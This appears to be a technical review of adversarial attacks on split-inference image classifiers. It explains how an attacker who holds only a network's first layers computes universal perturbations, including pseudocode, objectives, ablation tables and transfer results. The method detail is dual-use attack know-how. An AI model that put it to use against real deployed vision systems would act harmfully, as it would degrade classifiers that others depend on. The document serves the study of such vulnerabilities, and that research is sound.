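In the targeted examples that Rossolini and colleagues show, perturbations computed from only the first layers consist mostly of high-frequency components, meaning values that change sharply from one pixel to the next. They are also more visible in the image than perturbations computed from deeper layers with the same budget.

The cause is that early layers compute local features. In the usual version of ResNet50, a feature at edge depth 1/4 depends on a patch of 35 by 35 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, so no feature in the first quarter can respond to the shape of an animal that fills the frame. The patch is 91 pixels wide at depth 2/4 and wider than the image at depth 3/4. Many filters in the first quarter detect edges and texture by giving neighbouring pixels weights of opposite sign. A gradual change in brightness across the picture is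 nearly constant within such a filter, so most of it cancels out.

The two-feature network does the same if x1 and x2 are neighbouring pixels. Raising both by 0.05 raises each feature by 0.1, but raising one and lowering the other by 0.05 changes each feature by 0.3, in opposite directions. An attacker who wants to turn the features as far as possible will therefore choose alternating signs, which form stripes, dots and checks over a whole image. Deeper features combine larger areas of the image, so patterns aimed at them can contain larger and smoother shapes.

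The l-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel separately, regardless of how the changes are arranged, so it does not penalise visible grain. With ε = 10/255, two neighbouring pixels can move 10 levels in opposite directions and end up 20 levels further apart, which shows up as grain on a clear sky or a plain wall. A smooth pattern that spreads the same 20 levels over a hundred pixels can be much harder to see. This difference matters only where people look at the altered pictures.

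High frequency alone does not make a pattern effective. Random noise also changes sharply from pixel to pixel, but Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that in VGG16 it affected only the shallow layers. A plain checkerboard of squares two pixels wide also disturbed the middle and deep layers. Most networks classified the checkerboard alone as "window screen", a class whose photographs contain such grids. A regular texture can evidently resemble something the later layers were trained to recognise, whereas noise contains little that they can use.

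This makes the checkerboard a challenging baseline for any attack that needs a stolen edge part. It requires no network, images or computation. With a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range, about two and a half times 10/255, Zhang, Benz and colleagues used it to cut the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers to 25.3%, compared with 67.3% for random noise. Accuracy under the checkerboard ranged from 2.3% on MobileNetV2 to 50.5% on SENet. To show that the stolen layers help the attacker, an edge-only pattern has to do better than a checkerboard with the same budget on the same network.

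## Steering early features towards a chosen class

CosUAP-Edge can measure how far the features have moved, but not whether the direction is useful. Rossolini and colleagues also developed a targeted attack that uses labelled images to find a direction. The attacker picks a class, such as the tench, a freshwater fish among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and trains a small classifier to recognise it from the features on the device. The attacker then searches for a single pattern that makes this classifier classify almost any image as a tench. If the features resemble those of a tench when they leave the device, the cloud layers may also classify the image as a tench, or at least misclassify it.

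In the two-feature network used earlier, labelled pictures let the attacker find the right pattern. Suppose the attacker wants the answer B and has some pictures of B, all of which have h2 larger than h1. A classifier trained on them might score an image by h2 − h1, which equals 6(x2 − x1) in terms of the pixels. To raise that score, the attacker lowers x1 and raises x2, which gives (−0.05, +0.05), the pattern that works. Under the other hidden rule, B means that h1 is at least twice h2. The classifier would then learn something like h1 − 2h2, and the attacker would arrive at (+0.05, −0.05), which is again the right choice. The cosine was the same under both rules, so the attacker could not have used it to choose between the two patterns.

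The classifier can also learn the wrong pattern from the labels. If all the pictures of B happened to be brighter than the rest, it might learn h1 + h2 instead. Raising both pixels would increase that score but leave the answer at A.

### Training a classifier on each key layer

The attacker sorts the pictures into two sets, D_t with about 50 images of the target class and D_o with about 1,000 images of anything else. For each key layer l on the device, the attacker trains a separate binary classifier g^l, which takes the features f^l(x) and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

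E[L_b(g^l(f^l(x)), t(x))],

where t(x) is 1 for images in D_t and 0 for images in D_o. L_b is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −log g^l for a target image and −log(1 − g^l) for any other. The weights of the edge part stay fixed throughout.

Each classifier has three stages:

1. A convolution with 3 by 3 filters, which has as many output channels as input channels.
2. An average over all positions, which reduces each channel to a single number.
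3. Two fully connected layers, the first with 128 units and a ReLU, the second with one output.

Rossolini and colleagues included the averaging so that the classifier would respond to which channels are active, not where in the picture they are active. Their pseudocode goes further, because it has no ReLU between the convolution and the average. Without one, averaging the convolution's output is equivalent, except for effects at the picture's borders, to averaging each input channel and then multiplying by a matrix. The classifier therefore relies almost entirely on the average strength of each channel.

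A score that depends on channel averages suits a universal pattern, which has to work wherever the objects in a picture are. It also favours repeated textures, because to raise the score the attacker has to push each channel up or down by roughly the same amount across the whole picture.

The averaging also limits overfitting, the main danger with so few target pictures. On ResNet50's features, the classifier has about 620,000 weights at the end of the first quarter of the backbone and about 38 million at the end of the last quarter, which is more than ResNet50 itself has. Most of these weights are redundant, because a much smaller matrix could do most of what the convolution does.

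A larger classifier that used the position of every feature could recognise the 50 pictures by incidental details of background or framing. The attack would then steer images towards those details, which may not affect the cloud layers' output, so the pattern would be weaker even though the classifier fitted its training pictures better. Rossolini and colleagues say they kept the architecture simple for this reason. They also warn that the risk grows with depth, although knowing deeper layers otherwise helps the attacker.

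With 50 target images and 1,000 others, a classifier that labelled every image "not the target" would be right 95% of the time. Rossolini and colleagues avoid this by sampling target images more often, so that each class makes up about half of the training examples. They train for 50 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 100, using Adam, a standard training algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.001. If each epoch draws 1,050 images, the classifier trains on each target image about ten times per epoch and about 500 times in all, so it could easily memorise them.

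### Finding one pattern for all the classifiers

Once the attacker has the classifiers, the search looks much like CosUAP-Edge. The classifiers' outputs replace the cosines, and the attacker now raises the total instead of lowering it:

Φ(x, δ) = Σ_{l in L_edge} ∇_δ g^l(f^l(x + δ)) / ‖∇_δ g^l(f^l(x + δ))‖₂,

δ_{t+1} = clip(δ_t + α · sign(Σ_{x in B} Φ(x, δ_t)), −ε, +ε).

In the chain rule, the gradient of g^l with respect to the features takes the place of ∇_h L, the factor that depends on the hidden cloud layers. The whole attack is as follows:

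```
for each key layer l on the device:
    train g_l on f_l(x), with label 1 for x in D_t and 0 for x in D_o
    freeze the weights of g_l

δ = 0
for up to 20 epochs:
    for each batch B of 100 images from D_opt:
        total = 0
        for each image x in B and each key layer l:
            v = gradient of g_l(f_l(x + δ)) with respect to δ
            total = total + v / length(v)
        δ = clip(δ + (2/255) · sign(total), −ε, +ε)
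```

D_opt is another 1,000 images, which the attacker does not have to label. Starting at δ = 0 works here because the classifier's score, unlike the cosine, is not at a maximum when the image is clean.

Training the classifiers is an extra step that CosUAP-Edge does not need, but the attacker computes the pattern in advance, so speed matters little.

### Why normalise the gradients?

As in CosUAP-Edge, normalisation balances layers whose gradients differ in length. The attacker divides each gradient by its length before summing over the images, so normalisation also changes how much each image counts, even when the device holds only one key layer. With a single layer, normalising once after summing over the batch would have no effect, because the sign step ignores the length of the total.

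The shape of the classifier's output explains why images would otherwise count so unequally. A binary classifier usually computes a raw score s, which can be any number, and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The gradient of the probability is

∇_δ p = p(1 − p) · ∇_δ s.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a borderline image with p = 0.5 and about 0.01 for a confidently rejected image with p = 0.01. If the gradients of s are equally long, the borderline image counts 25 times as much as the rejected one, even though p must rise further for the rejected image. Dividing each image's gradient by its length removes this factor, so every image has equal weight in determining the direction in which each pixel changes.

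With normalisation, it also doesn't matter whether the attacker raises the raw score, the probability or its logarithm, because for a given image and layer the three gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length.

Normalisation has a drawback: it gives images that the classifier already assigns to the chosen class as much weight as those it does not. Without normalisation, the images already assigned to the class have little influence on the search, because the factor p(1 − p) is also about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Experiments are needed to determine whether the gain outweighs this drawback.

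### What the ablations show

Rossolini and colleagues ran an ablation, switching off parts of the method to see what each contributes. They tested normalisation and the combination of layers on ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, with the tench as the target class and a budget of 10/255. They measured accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack, whether or not the network predicts "tench". The single-layer versions use the layer at the split point.

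| Network | Normalised | Layers used | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | One | 37.01% | 30.21% | 35.33% | 25.92% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | One | 33.13% | 23.42% | 34.43% | 26.66% |
| ResNet50 | No | All key layers | 37.01% | 36.29% | 31.11% | 24.52% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | All key layers | 33.13% | 28.96% | 29.68% | 22.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | No | One | 16.77% | 18.41% | 30.23% | 19.51% |
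| MobileNetV2 | Yes | One | 12.25% | 18.45% | 18.23% | 19.57% |
| MobileNetV2 | No | All key layers | 16.77% | 18.23% | 27.57% | 18.95% |
| MobileNetV2 | Yes | All key layers | 12.25% | 15.29% | 14.33% | 10.25% |

At edge depth 1/4 there is only one key layer, so the choice between one layer and all of them makes no difference there.

Normalisation is the more reliable of the two. It strengthens the attack in all six cases where the attacker combines several layers, by up to 13 percentage points. With one layer, it helps by 4 to 12 points in four of the eight cases and changes accuracy by less than a point in the other four. With only one layer there is nothing to balance, so these gains must come from reweighting the images.

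Combining layers does not always strengthen the attack. On ResNet50 at depth 2/4, adding the classifier from the first quarter raises accuracy from 23.42% to 28.96% with normalised gradients, and from 30.21% to 36.29% without them. Rossolini and colleagues conclude that the attack is more effective when it uses both normalisation and multiple layers. In the other five comparisons with normalised gradients, using all the layers does lower accuracy, by between 3 and 9 points.

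A comparison with the single-layer attacks suggests why. Using two layers seems to give the attacker roughly the average of a more effective layer and a less effective one. On ResNet50, the normalised attack leaves 33.13% accuracy with only the first key layer and 23.42% with only the second. The average is 28.3%, close to the 28.96% left when the attack uses both. On MobileNetV2, the two layers leave 12.25% and 18.45% separately, an average of 15.4%, and 15.29% together. The combined attack beats every single-layer attack only when it uses all four layers, leaving 22.42% accuracy on ResNet50 and 10.25% on MobileNetV2.

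An attacker who holds more layers can ignore some of them. If the device runs three quarters of ResNet50, the attacker could cut accuracy to 23.42% by using only the classifier at depth 2/4, compared with 29.68% using all three classifiers. On MobileNetV2, an attacker with half or three quarters of the backbone would do best to use only the first quarter. So when the attack gets weaker with more layers on the device, the cause is a poor choice of layers rather than protection from the deeper split.

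The edge-only attacker, however, has no predictions to help find the best layer. Using all the layers is a sensible precaution because it avoids relying entirely on the worst one. The attacker could also test the attack on a public network of the same architecture, split at the same point, to see which layers work best. That would help only if the same layers work best in the private network.

The table gives one figure for each setting, so differences of a point or so may be chance. It also covers only one target class, the tench, and the choice of class matters a good deal. Rossolini and colleagues chose five classes at random for their main experiments, and patterns aimed at the warthog and the hermit crab were weaker than those aimed at the others, especially when the attacker had only the edge part. The best combination of layers for the tench may therefore not be the best for other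 classes.

They also varied the budget from 8/255 to 32/255, again with the tench as the target. The attack's strength depended heavily on the budget, and they considered 16/255 a reasonable compromise between a strong attack and a small change to the image. In one example, with a pattern from the first quarter of MobileNetV2, the network misclassified a picture of an axolotl with 29% confidence at 16/255 and 90% at 24/255.

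### How many pictures, and which ones?

The 50 target pictures are the hardest part of the data for an attacker to collect. Rossolini and colleagues varied their number from 5 to 50, with a quarter or half of the backbone on the device. They kept the 1,000 other images and the number of search steps fixed. More target pictures generally made the attack stronger on both ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, because the classifier learned more about the class and less about the particular pictures. The test stopped at 50 because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so it does not show whether an attacker with several hundred would do better still.

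The number of other images mattered less. With 50 target images, changing it made no notable difference on ResNet50, but on MobileNetV2 the attack was stronger with fewer other images. Rossolini and colleagues suspect that the result depends on which images the attacker chooses, but they leave the question open.

Their test with CIFAR-10 pictures as the other images supports the same conclusion for shallow cuts. The substitution weakened the attack only slightly when the device held a quarter of ResNet50's backbone, but much more when it held the whole backbone. This may be because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged, so a classifier can separate them from sharp photographs of tench by fine detail alone, without learning anything about fish. Steering images towards finer detail may still disturb the early layers considerably, but in the deep layers it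 is a poor substitute for steering them towards the shape and markings of a fish.

An attacker with a stolen camera can obtain the necessary data fairly easily. Frames copied from the camera can serve as the non-target images and as the images for the search, neither of which needs detailed labels. The target pictures can come from anywhere, including a web search, although in the experiments they came from the same collection as the test images, which probably made the attacker's task easier.

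### The earlier method for whole networks

Attackers could steer an image using classifiers on hidden layers before anyone applied the idea to split networks. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Feature Distribution Attack, in which the attacker has one complete network and wants to fool a different one. Perturbations computed from a network's final output tend to fit that network too closely. Inkawhich and colleagues reasoned that features in the middle of a network depend more on the task than on the particular network, so a perturbation that makes these features resemble those of the target class should transfer better.

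For each layer and class, Inkawhich and colleagues trained a binary classifier to estimate p(y = c | f^l(x)), the probability that the features at layer l come from an image of class c. They then changed each image to raise the probability of the target class at one chosen layer. The classifiers had two hidden layers of 200 units and took the value of every feature at every position as a separate input, which requires about 40 million weights at ResNet50's best layer. They could train that many weights because they used the whole ImageNet training set, about 1.3 million images. An attacker with only 50 images of the target class would overfit a classifier of this size.

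In tests with randomly chosen target classes and a budget of 16/255, perturbations computed on ResNet50 made DenseNet-121, another classifier, give the chosen answer for 12.6% of images. The better of two attacks on the output layer managed 2.9%. Inkawhich and colleagues also tried adding a feature disruption term,

η · ‖f^l(x + δ) − f^l(x)‖₂ / ‖f^l(x)‖₂,

which grows as the features move away from their clean values. This raised the success rate to 24.3%. The term resembles the objective of CosUAP-Edge, except that it measures distance and not direction. They also tested it alone as an untargeted attack, and when they computed perturbations on DenseNet-121 it did slightly better than the versions that used a classifier. An edge-only attacker could add such a term to the targeted attack, since it needs neither labels nor cloud layers.

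*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to several layers and is the closest forerunner of the edge-only attack. It sums the objectives of up to five layers with equal weights and uses smaller classifiers, with two convolutions and one fully connected layer. For attacks transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet-121, the targeted success rate rose from 19.4% with one layer to 28.4% with two and 38.6% with five. These figures are each averaged over 75,000 attacks, so they are much stronger evidence for combining layers than the tench ablation. In the other direction, from DenseNet-121 to ResNet50, adding a third layer did not help, but adding a fourth raised the rate from 22.2% to 43.7%.

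Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved success against a second network. All five layers they chose for ResNet50 lie in the second and third quarters of the backbone, although the end of the first quarter was also a candidate. An edge-only attacker therefore has none of the five at depth 1/4 and two at depth 2/4. However, Inkawhich and colleagues aimed to fool other networks, so the best layers for attacking the rest of the same network could be different.

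They also found that the best layers for a given source network stayed much the same whichever network they attacked. They suggest that an attacker with two networks of their own can find the best layers by attacking one from the other, then use those layers against a hidden target. This is some evidence that an edge-only attacker could practise on public networks.

Adding the source network's final output to the objective raised the success rate from 38.6% to 57.9%. The edge-only attacker has no final output to add, so it loses the part of the method that helped most with the last layers.

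| | Inkawhich and colleagues | Rossolini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers the attacker works on | Any layers of a complete network the attacker owns | The first layers of the target network itself |
| What the perturbation must fool | A different network | The hidden remainder of the same network |
| Perturbation | A new one for each image | One for all images |
| Pictures for the classifiers | The ImageNet training set | 50 of the target class and 1,000 others |
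| How layers are combined | Equal weights | Each gradient divided by its length |
| How the attacker chooses layers | By success against a second network | All key layers on the device |

Rossolini and colleagues describe their attacks as the first with edge-only knowledge in split inference. This claim is about the setting more than the basic calculation, because the simplest form of the single-layer attack of 2020 already cut the network off at layer l, attached a classifier there and ignored everything after it. An attacker with only the first layers could have run it, given enough training images and a guess at the best layer. Rossolini and colleagues add a version that works with few images, produces one pattern for all images and gives the attacker a reasonable default when there is no feedback.

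Needing fewer pictures helps the attacker, but those pictures also need not be the ones the target was trained on. In their multi-layer study, Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks on two sets of pictures that shared ten classes but no images. The attack reached the chosen class 78.5% of the time when the source and target networks had learned from the same set, and 63.1% of the time when they had learned from different sets. The edge-only attacker is better off here because the device holds the target's own layers, so only the small classifiers have to learn from other pictures.

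The 2020 work also suggests that targeted attacks may be harder when the cut is shallow. Inkawhich and colleagues used their classifiers to measure how much a perturbation raised the probability of the target class at each layer. Classes were separable to some extent at every layer they tested, even those near the input, so a classifier can learn something from early features. But when they computed perturbations from early layers, the target's probability rose most in the early layers and less in the deeper ones, even within the network they had used to compute them. These perturbations still caused many errors. The later layers amplified the disturbance, but mostly not towards the chosen class.

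## How far the perturbations carry into the hidden layers

An attacker with only the first quarter of the backbone can make three of the four ImageNet classifiers tested by Rossolini and colleagues misclassify more than 99% of images, but has almost no control over which wrong labels they output. The four classifiers are the convolutional networks ResNet50, Wide-ResNet101, MobileNetV2 and VGG16. Without an attack, public versions of these networks classify roughly 70% to 80% of ImageNet images correctly. The test set had 5,000 images, five from each class, and the main perturbation budgets were 10/255 and 16/255.

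### What each cut leaves in the cloud

The cuts follow each network's building blocks, so "a quarter of the backbone" means something different for each network. This table gives the number of blocks on the device, or the number of convolutional layers for VGG16.

| Edge depth | ResNet50 | Wide-ResNet101 | MobileNetV2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 33 | 4 of 17 | 4 of 13 |
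| 2/4 | 7 of 16 | 7 of 33 | 8 of 17 | 7 of 13 |
| 3/4 | 13 of 16 | 30 of 33 | 12 of 17 | 10 of 13 |
| 4/4 | 16 of 16 | 33 of 33 | 17 of 17 | 13 of 13 |

The quarters differ greatly in size. ResNet50's first quarter holds about 225,000 of the network's 25.6 million weights, or less than 1%. In Wide-ResNet101, the third quarter has 23 of the 33 blocks, so an attacker at depth 2/4 lacks nearly four fifths of the backbone's blocks.

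At depth 4/4, the server keeps only the classification head. ResNet50's head averages each channel over the image and multiplies the result by one matrix of about two million weights. VGG16's head has three layers and about 124 million of the network's 138 million weights, so a device with the whole backbone holds only about a tenth of them.

Rossolini and colleagues also defined cuts for two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-S, after the second, fifth, seventh and eleventh of their twelve blocks, so even the deepest cut leaves the server one block and the head. A transformer divides the image into patches, and from the first block onwards each patch can use information from all the others. Patterns in a transformer's early layers therefore need not be as fine-grained as those in a convolutional network's, and the convolutional results below are a poor guide to transformers.

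### Causing errors

The next table shows accuracy under CosUAP-Edge, the untargeted attack that turns the device's features away from their clean values. The last three columns give the accuracy under patterns computed on a complete network, first the target and then the most and least effective of the other three networks.

| Network attacked | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | Target itself | Best surrogate | Worst surrogate |
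|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.62% | 2.58% | 2.60% | 0.20% | 0.70% | 11.15% (ResNet50) | 19.93% (VGG16) |
| ResNet50 | 0.68% | 2.58% | 1.36% | 0.86% | 0.68% | 8.71% (Wide-ResNet101) | 45.24% (MobileNetV2) |
| VGG16 | 0.82% | 1.52% | 0.82% | 0.48% | 0.44% | 8.76% (ResNet50) | 28.76% (MobileNetV2) |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 20.98% | 10.33% | 4.72% | 2.32% | 1.80% | 20.04% (ResNet50) | 63.28% (MobileNetV2) |

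The perturbation budget for this comparison was probably 16/255. In its targeted attacks, patterns computed on the complete target network sent 89% to 98% of images to the chosen class. In a separate test at 10/255, the rate stayed below 80% for every network and class, so that budget seems too small to produce the higher rates.

Under the shallowest attack, ResNet50 classifies about 34 of the 5,000 images correctly, or about 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With 999 wrong classes, a large change in the direction of the features moves nearly every image across some decision boundary.

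An attack built from the stolen layers also lowers accuracy more than a plain checkerboard does, at least on MobileNetV2. The checkerboard left that network with 2.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, while the edge-only pattern left it with 0.62%, probably at a smaller budget. The difference is small because MobileNetV2 is so fragile. Other classifiers resisted the checkerboard much better, so the stolen layers probably help the attacker more against them.

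Edge-only patterns beat the best surrogate in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and depth. The exception is Wide-ResNet101 at depth 1/4, where a pattern made on ResNet50 does about a point better. Relying on a surrogate is also risky. Against ResNet50, the worst surrogate leaves more than five times as much accuracy as the best, and an attacker who sees no predictions can't tell whether their surrogate is good or bad.

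The surrogates had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same training images as the target, which real attackers can rarely arrange. But Rossolini and colleagues used a standard universal attack on the surrogates, and attacks designed to transfer can do much better. When Inkawhich and colleagues computed perturbations for individual images on ResNet50, an attack on its output layer made DenseNet-121 wrong 44.3% of the time. An attack on ResNet50's hidden features raised that to as much as 87.3%.

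On MobileNetV2, the pattern computed from the first quarter of the network is slightly stronger than the one computed from the complete network (0.62% against 0.70%). An attacker with the complete network also has its first quarter and could run CosUAP-Edge on it, so some white-box attack must at least match the edge-only result. The white-box figure therefore reflects one particular method. When Rossolini and colleagues describe their attacks as comparable to attacks with full knowledge, they are comparing them with that method.

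Wide-ResNet101 is the only network where a shallow cut clearly protects the cloud part, possibly because 30 blocks follow the first quarter, compared with 13 in ResNet50. But at depth 3/4 both networks have three blocks left, and Wide-ResNet101 still keeps more of its accuracy, 4.72% against 1.36%. Even the white-box pattern works less well on it. Wide-ResNet101 may just be harder to fool, and a single network of this kind is not enough to separate the two explanations.

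For the other three networks, the pattern from the first quarter works better than the one from the first half. On ResNet50, the results are 0.68% against 2.58%, a difference of about 95 images. As in the tench experiments, adding a layer may weaken the contribution of a more effective one.

An attacker at a shallow cut who only wants to cause errors therefore does better without a target class. On ResNet50 at depth 1/4, even the targeted attack at 16/255 left 19.50% accuracy, compared with 0.68% for CosUAP-Edge. Similarly, among Inkawhich and colleagues' attacks from early layers, the version that also pushed features away from their clean values caused the most errors.

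### Why the later layers do not recover

Trained networks seem to be bad at correcting abnormal early features in later layers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that adversarial inputs produce feature distributions that differ substantially from normal ones at every level of the network. Retraining only the early layers on adversarial images made the networks much less susceptible, while retraining only the late layers did not make them robust. If late layers cannot learn to correct abnormal early features even with adversarial training, ordinary cloud layers are unlikely to correct them.

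Inkawhich and colleagues left the first 11 layers of VGG19 out of their tests because disturbing them had shown very little effect on classification. Yet Rossolini and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the similar VGG16 to 0.82% using its first four convolutional layers. But Inkawhich and colleagues wanted to fool other networks, mostly into predicting a chosen class, and a disturbance that ruins one network's own later layers may do little to another network. The gap is still large enough to make VGG a good candidate for repeating the experiment.

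### Choosing the answer

Targeted attacks are measured by their target success rate, the share of images that the full network assigns to the chosen class, which here is "brain coral".

| Network attacked | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | Target itself | Best surrogate | Worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 4.26% | 4.26% | 7.04% | 67.66% | 97.91% | 34.39% (ResNet50) | 24.90% (Wide-ResNet101) |
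| ResNet50 | 0.14% | 10.27% | 38.63% | 90.17% | 94.30% | 59.87% (Wide-ResNet101) | 15.61% (MobileNetV2) |
| VGG16 | 0.06% | 1.78% | 44.62% | 80.36% | 96.90% | 66.11% (MobileNetV2) | 28.17% (Wide-ResNet101) |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 0.16% | 7.78% | 40.94% | 74.51% | 89.22% | 36.75% (ResNet50) | 6.08% (MobileNetV2) |

Brain coral makes up 0.1% of the test images, so a network that made no mistakes would predict it 0.1% of the time without an attack. At depth 1/4, the attacked ResNet50, VGG16 and Wide-ResNet101 predict it at practically the same rate. The attacker used 50 labelled images and a trained classifier to steer the features towards brain coral, but almost none of that effect carried through the hidden layers.

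Most of the attacker's control comes from knowing the last quarter of the backbone. In ResNet50, adding those three blocks to the layers the attacker knows raises the success rate from 38.63% to 90.17%. Knowing the head as well would add only four percentage points in ResNet50 but 30 in MobileNetV2, although the head is a single layer in both.

A targeted attack, which aims for a particular answer, often works better with a surrogate than with the edge layers alone. At half depth or less, the edge-only attack does worse than even the worst surrogate on three of the four networks. At depth 3/4 it beats the best surrogate only on Wide-ResNet101. At depth 4/4, where the device runs the whole backbone, it beats the best surrogate on all four.

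Rossolini and colleagues attribute high black-box success mainly to similar architectures, such as ResNet50 and Wide-ResNet101. This fits ResNet50's 59.87%, but the highest transfer rate in the table, 66.11%, is from MobileNetV2 to VGG16, which have quite different designs. The choice of target class may explain part of that rate, since brain coral is unusually easy to reach. VGG16 also classified most images as brain coral in the untargeted attack by Zhang, Benz and colleagues.

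Other classes are much harder to target. When the target was the warthog, the network classified an example image as "window screen", even though the pattern was computed from the whole ResNet50 backbone. The brain coral figures are therefore close to the best an edge-only attacker can expect, and one who needs a specific unpopular class would do worse at every depth.

### Where the predictions go instead

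The errors fall unevenly across the wrong classes. Rossolini and colleagues counted the most frequent predictions under targeted attacks at 10/255. Without an attack, the most common class was predicted about ten times in 5,000 images. This table gives the most common class under attack and its approximate share of predictions.

| Edge depth | MobileNetV2, aimed at the tench | ResNet50, aimed at brain coral |
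|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Window screen, about a third | Chainlink fence, 3% to 4% |
| 2/4 | Window screen, just under a tenth | Quilt, 3% to 4% |
| 3/4 | Brain coral, just under a tenth | Brain coral, about a third |
| 4/4 | Tench, about a fifth | Brain coral, about two thirds |

Rossolini and colleagues compare the effect at shallow depths to a targeted attack toward a class other than the intended one. The comparison fits MobileNetV2 at depth 1/4, where a pattern meant to suggest a fish makes the network classify a third of all images as window screens. It fits ResNet50 at the same depth much less well. There, the network predicts chainlink fence at least fourteen times as often as it normally predicts any class, but it still assigns more than 95% of images to other classes.

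The runner-up classes at depth 1/4 include fire screen on MobileNetV2, and quilt and prison on ResNet50. Patterns from deeper layers add shower curtain, jigsaw puzzle and spider web. Many of these objects have a repeated texture, such as mesh, bars or stitching, and the patterns from shallow layers are also fine repeated textures. The plain checkerboard is a repeated texture too, and most networks classified it as a window screen.

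To see where the steering fails, Rossolini and colleagues plotted ResNet50's features with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a flat page while keeping close neighbours close. They plotted 50 brain coral images, 1,000 other images, and four versions of one test image, each with an added pattern from a different depth. In the features from the first two quarters of the network, all four versions moved towards the brain coral images. In the last two quarters, only the versions with patterns from deeper layers did. On MobileNetV2, shallow patterns aimed at brain coral got closer to the right region of the last layer than those aimed at the warthog.

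These plots follow a single image, and t-SNE can distort larger distances, so they illustrate the failure more than they prove it. Inkawhich and colleagues provide firmer evidence from 500 images. They compared their small classifiers' scores at each layer with the full network's output. The two were only weakly related in early layers, and agreement rose sharply only in the later part of the network. An early classifier can separate tench from other pictures using cues that the rest of the network hardly relies on, so the attacker can maximise those cues without changing the network's answer much.

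In DenseNet-121, pixels in large areas across the image influenced the classifiers at early layers. At the layers that worked best for attacks, the influence had narrowed to the regions that also mattered to the final answer.

### Dominant labels

Universal patterns made with full access also tend to push images into the same few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called these classes dominant labels and suggested that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images. If so, a push in an arbitrary direction is more likely to end in one of them. This would explain why shallow attacks lead to the same kinds of class and why brain coral is easier to reach than the warthog.

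*FG-UAP* found that the most common classes took an extremely large share of predictions on every network tested. The most common class was always the one the network gave when shown the pattern alone. Region size therefore can't fully explain which class wins, because the result also depends on how the network classifies the particular pattern.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tracks entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the class, at each layer of a network. Adding a targeted universal pattern lowered the entropy significantly, so the network reached its classification at an earlier layer than usual. The paper's explanation is that features from the pattern dominate those from the photograph. The study generated its patterns using complete networks. A pattern made using only the edge layers could dominate in the same way, but the attacker would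 not know which class the hidden layers would assign to it.

Running a pattern by itself through the complete network once would show which class it resembles, but the edge-only attacker cannot do this.

### Aiming at one class to hit another

Rossolini and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit the drift by optimising for one class to reach another. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on the 2020 feature attacks, had already tried something close to this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*. They attacked networks whose classes did not appear in the attacker's own models.

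The attacker first showed the target network ordinary images from the attacker's classes and recorded its predictions. If the target often classified lizards as snakes, for example, "lizard" could serve as a proxy for "snake". The attacker then computed a perturbation that gave an image lizard-like features in the attacker's networks, aiming to make the target classify it as a snake. The perturbations were specific to each image and had a budget of 16/255.

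| Class wanted | Proxy used | Target success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two dog classes | Spaniel | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Insect | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 2.1% |

These rates are averages over six target networks. The same idea worked between ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes. Perturbations aimed at "mountain tent" caused 59.5% of images to be classified as a campsite, but those aimed at "geyser" caused only 6.6% to be classified as a hot spring. All the class pairs had seemed strongly linked on ordinary images, so such a link does not guarantee a successful attack.

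As with ordinary transfer, attacking hidden features worked far better than attacking the output layer. With small vehicle as the proxy for large vehicle, the output-layer attack succeeded only 6.2% of the time. This is encouraging for an edge-only attacker, who has only hidden features to attack. But Inkawhich and colleagues had complete networks and chose the most useful layers, whereas an attacker at a shallow cut has only the layers that are least effective for steering the model's prediction.

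The edge-only attacker also lacks the target's outputs, which are needed to find the proxies. Inkawhich and colleagues think an attentive attacker could guess many of the proxies because the links were mostly intuitive, such as lizards with snakes and trains with large vehicles. The drift from shallow layers is less intuitive. For example, aiming at a tench produces window screens.

An attacker could instead practise on a public network cut at the same point, computing a pattern for each of many target classes and recording which classes the network predicts. The links between classes in the 2021 study were much the same across target architectures, so some of the attacker's findings might carry over. Those links came from clean images, though, and it is an open question whether the drift of edge-only patterns is equally stable. It can't be if the private network has different classes. For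 example, predictions can't drift to "window screen" in a classifier that only has ten types of vehicle.

Even with a good proxy, the attack's success would vary from image to image. When Inkawhich and colleagues used lizard as the proxy for snake, the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. The success of one fixed pattern for all images would presumably vary at least as much.

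### How far the results generalise

With 5,000 test images, the random choice of images could shift a result by at most about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the large differences between depths are real for the patterns tested. Each setting has only one figure, so it is harder to judge how much the results would change with another random start or another set of optimisation images.

The attacker's images and the test images both came from ImageNet's validation set. The attacker used all 50 of the set's pictures of the target class, which must include the five in the test set. That overlap hardly affects the results, because the test set has 5,000 images. The similarity between the attacker's other images and the test images matters more, as the weaker results with CIFAR-10 pictures at the deepest cut suggest. The networks had standard public weights from the torchvision library, and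 a private network trained on a few thousand street scenes could have quite different early features.

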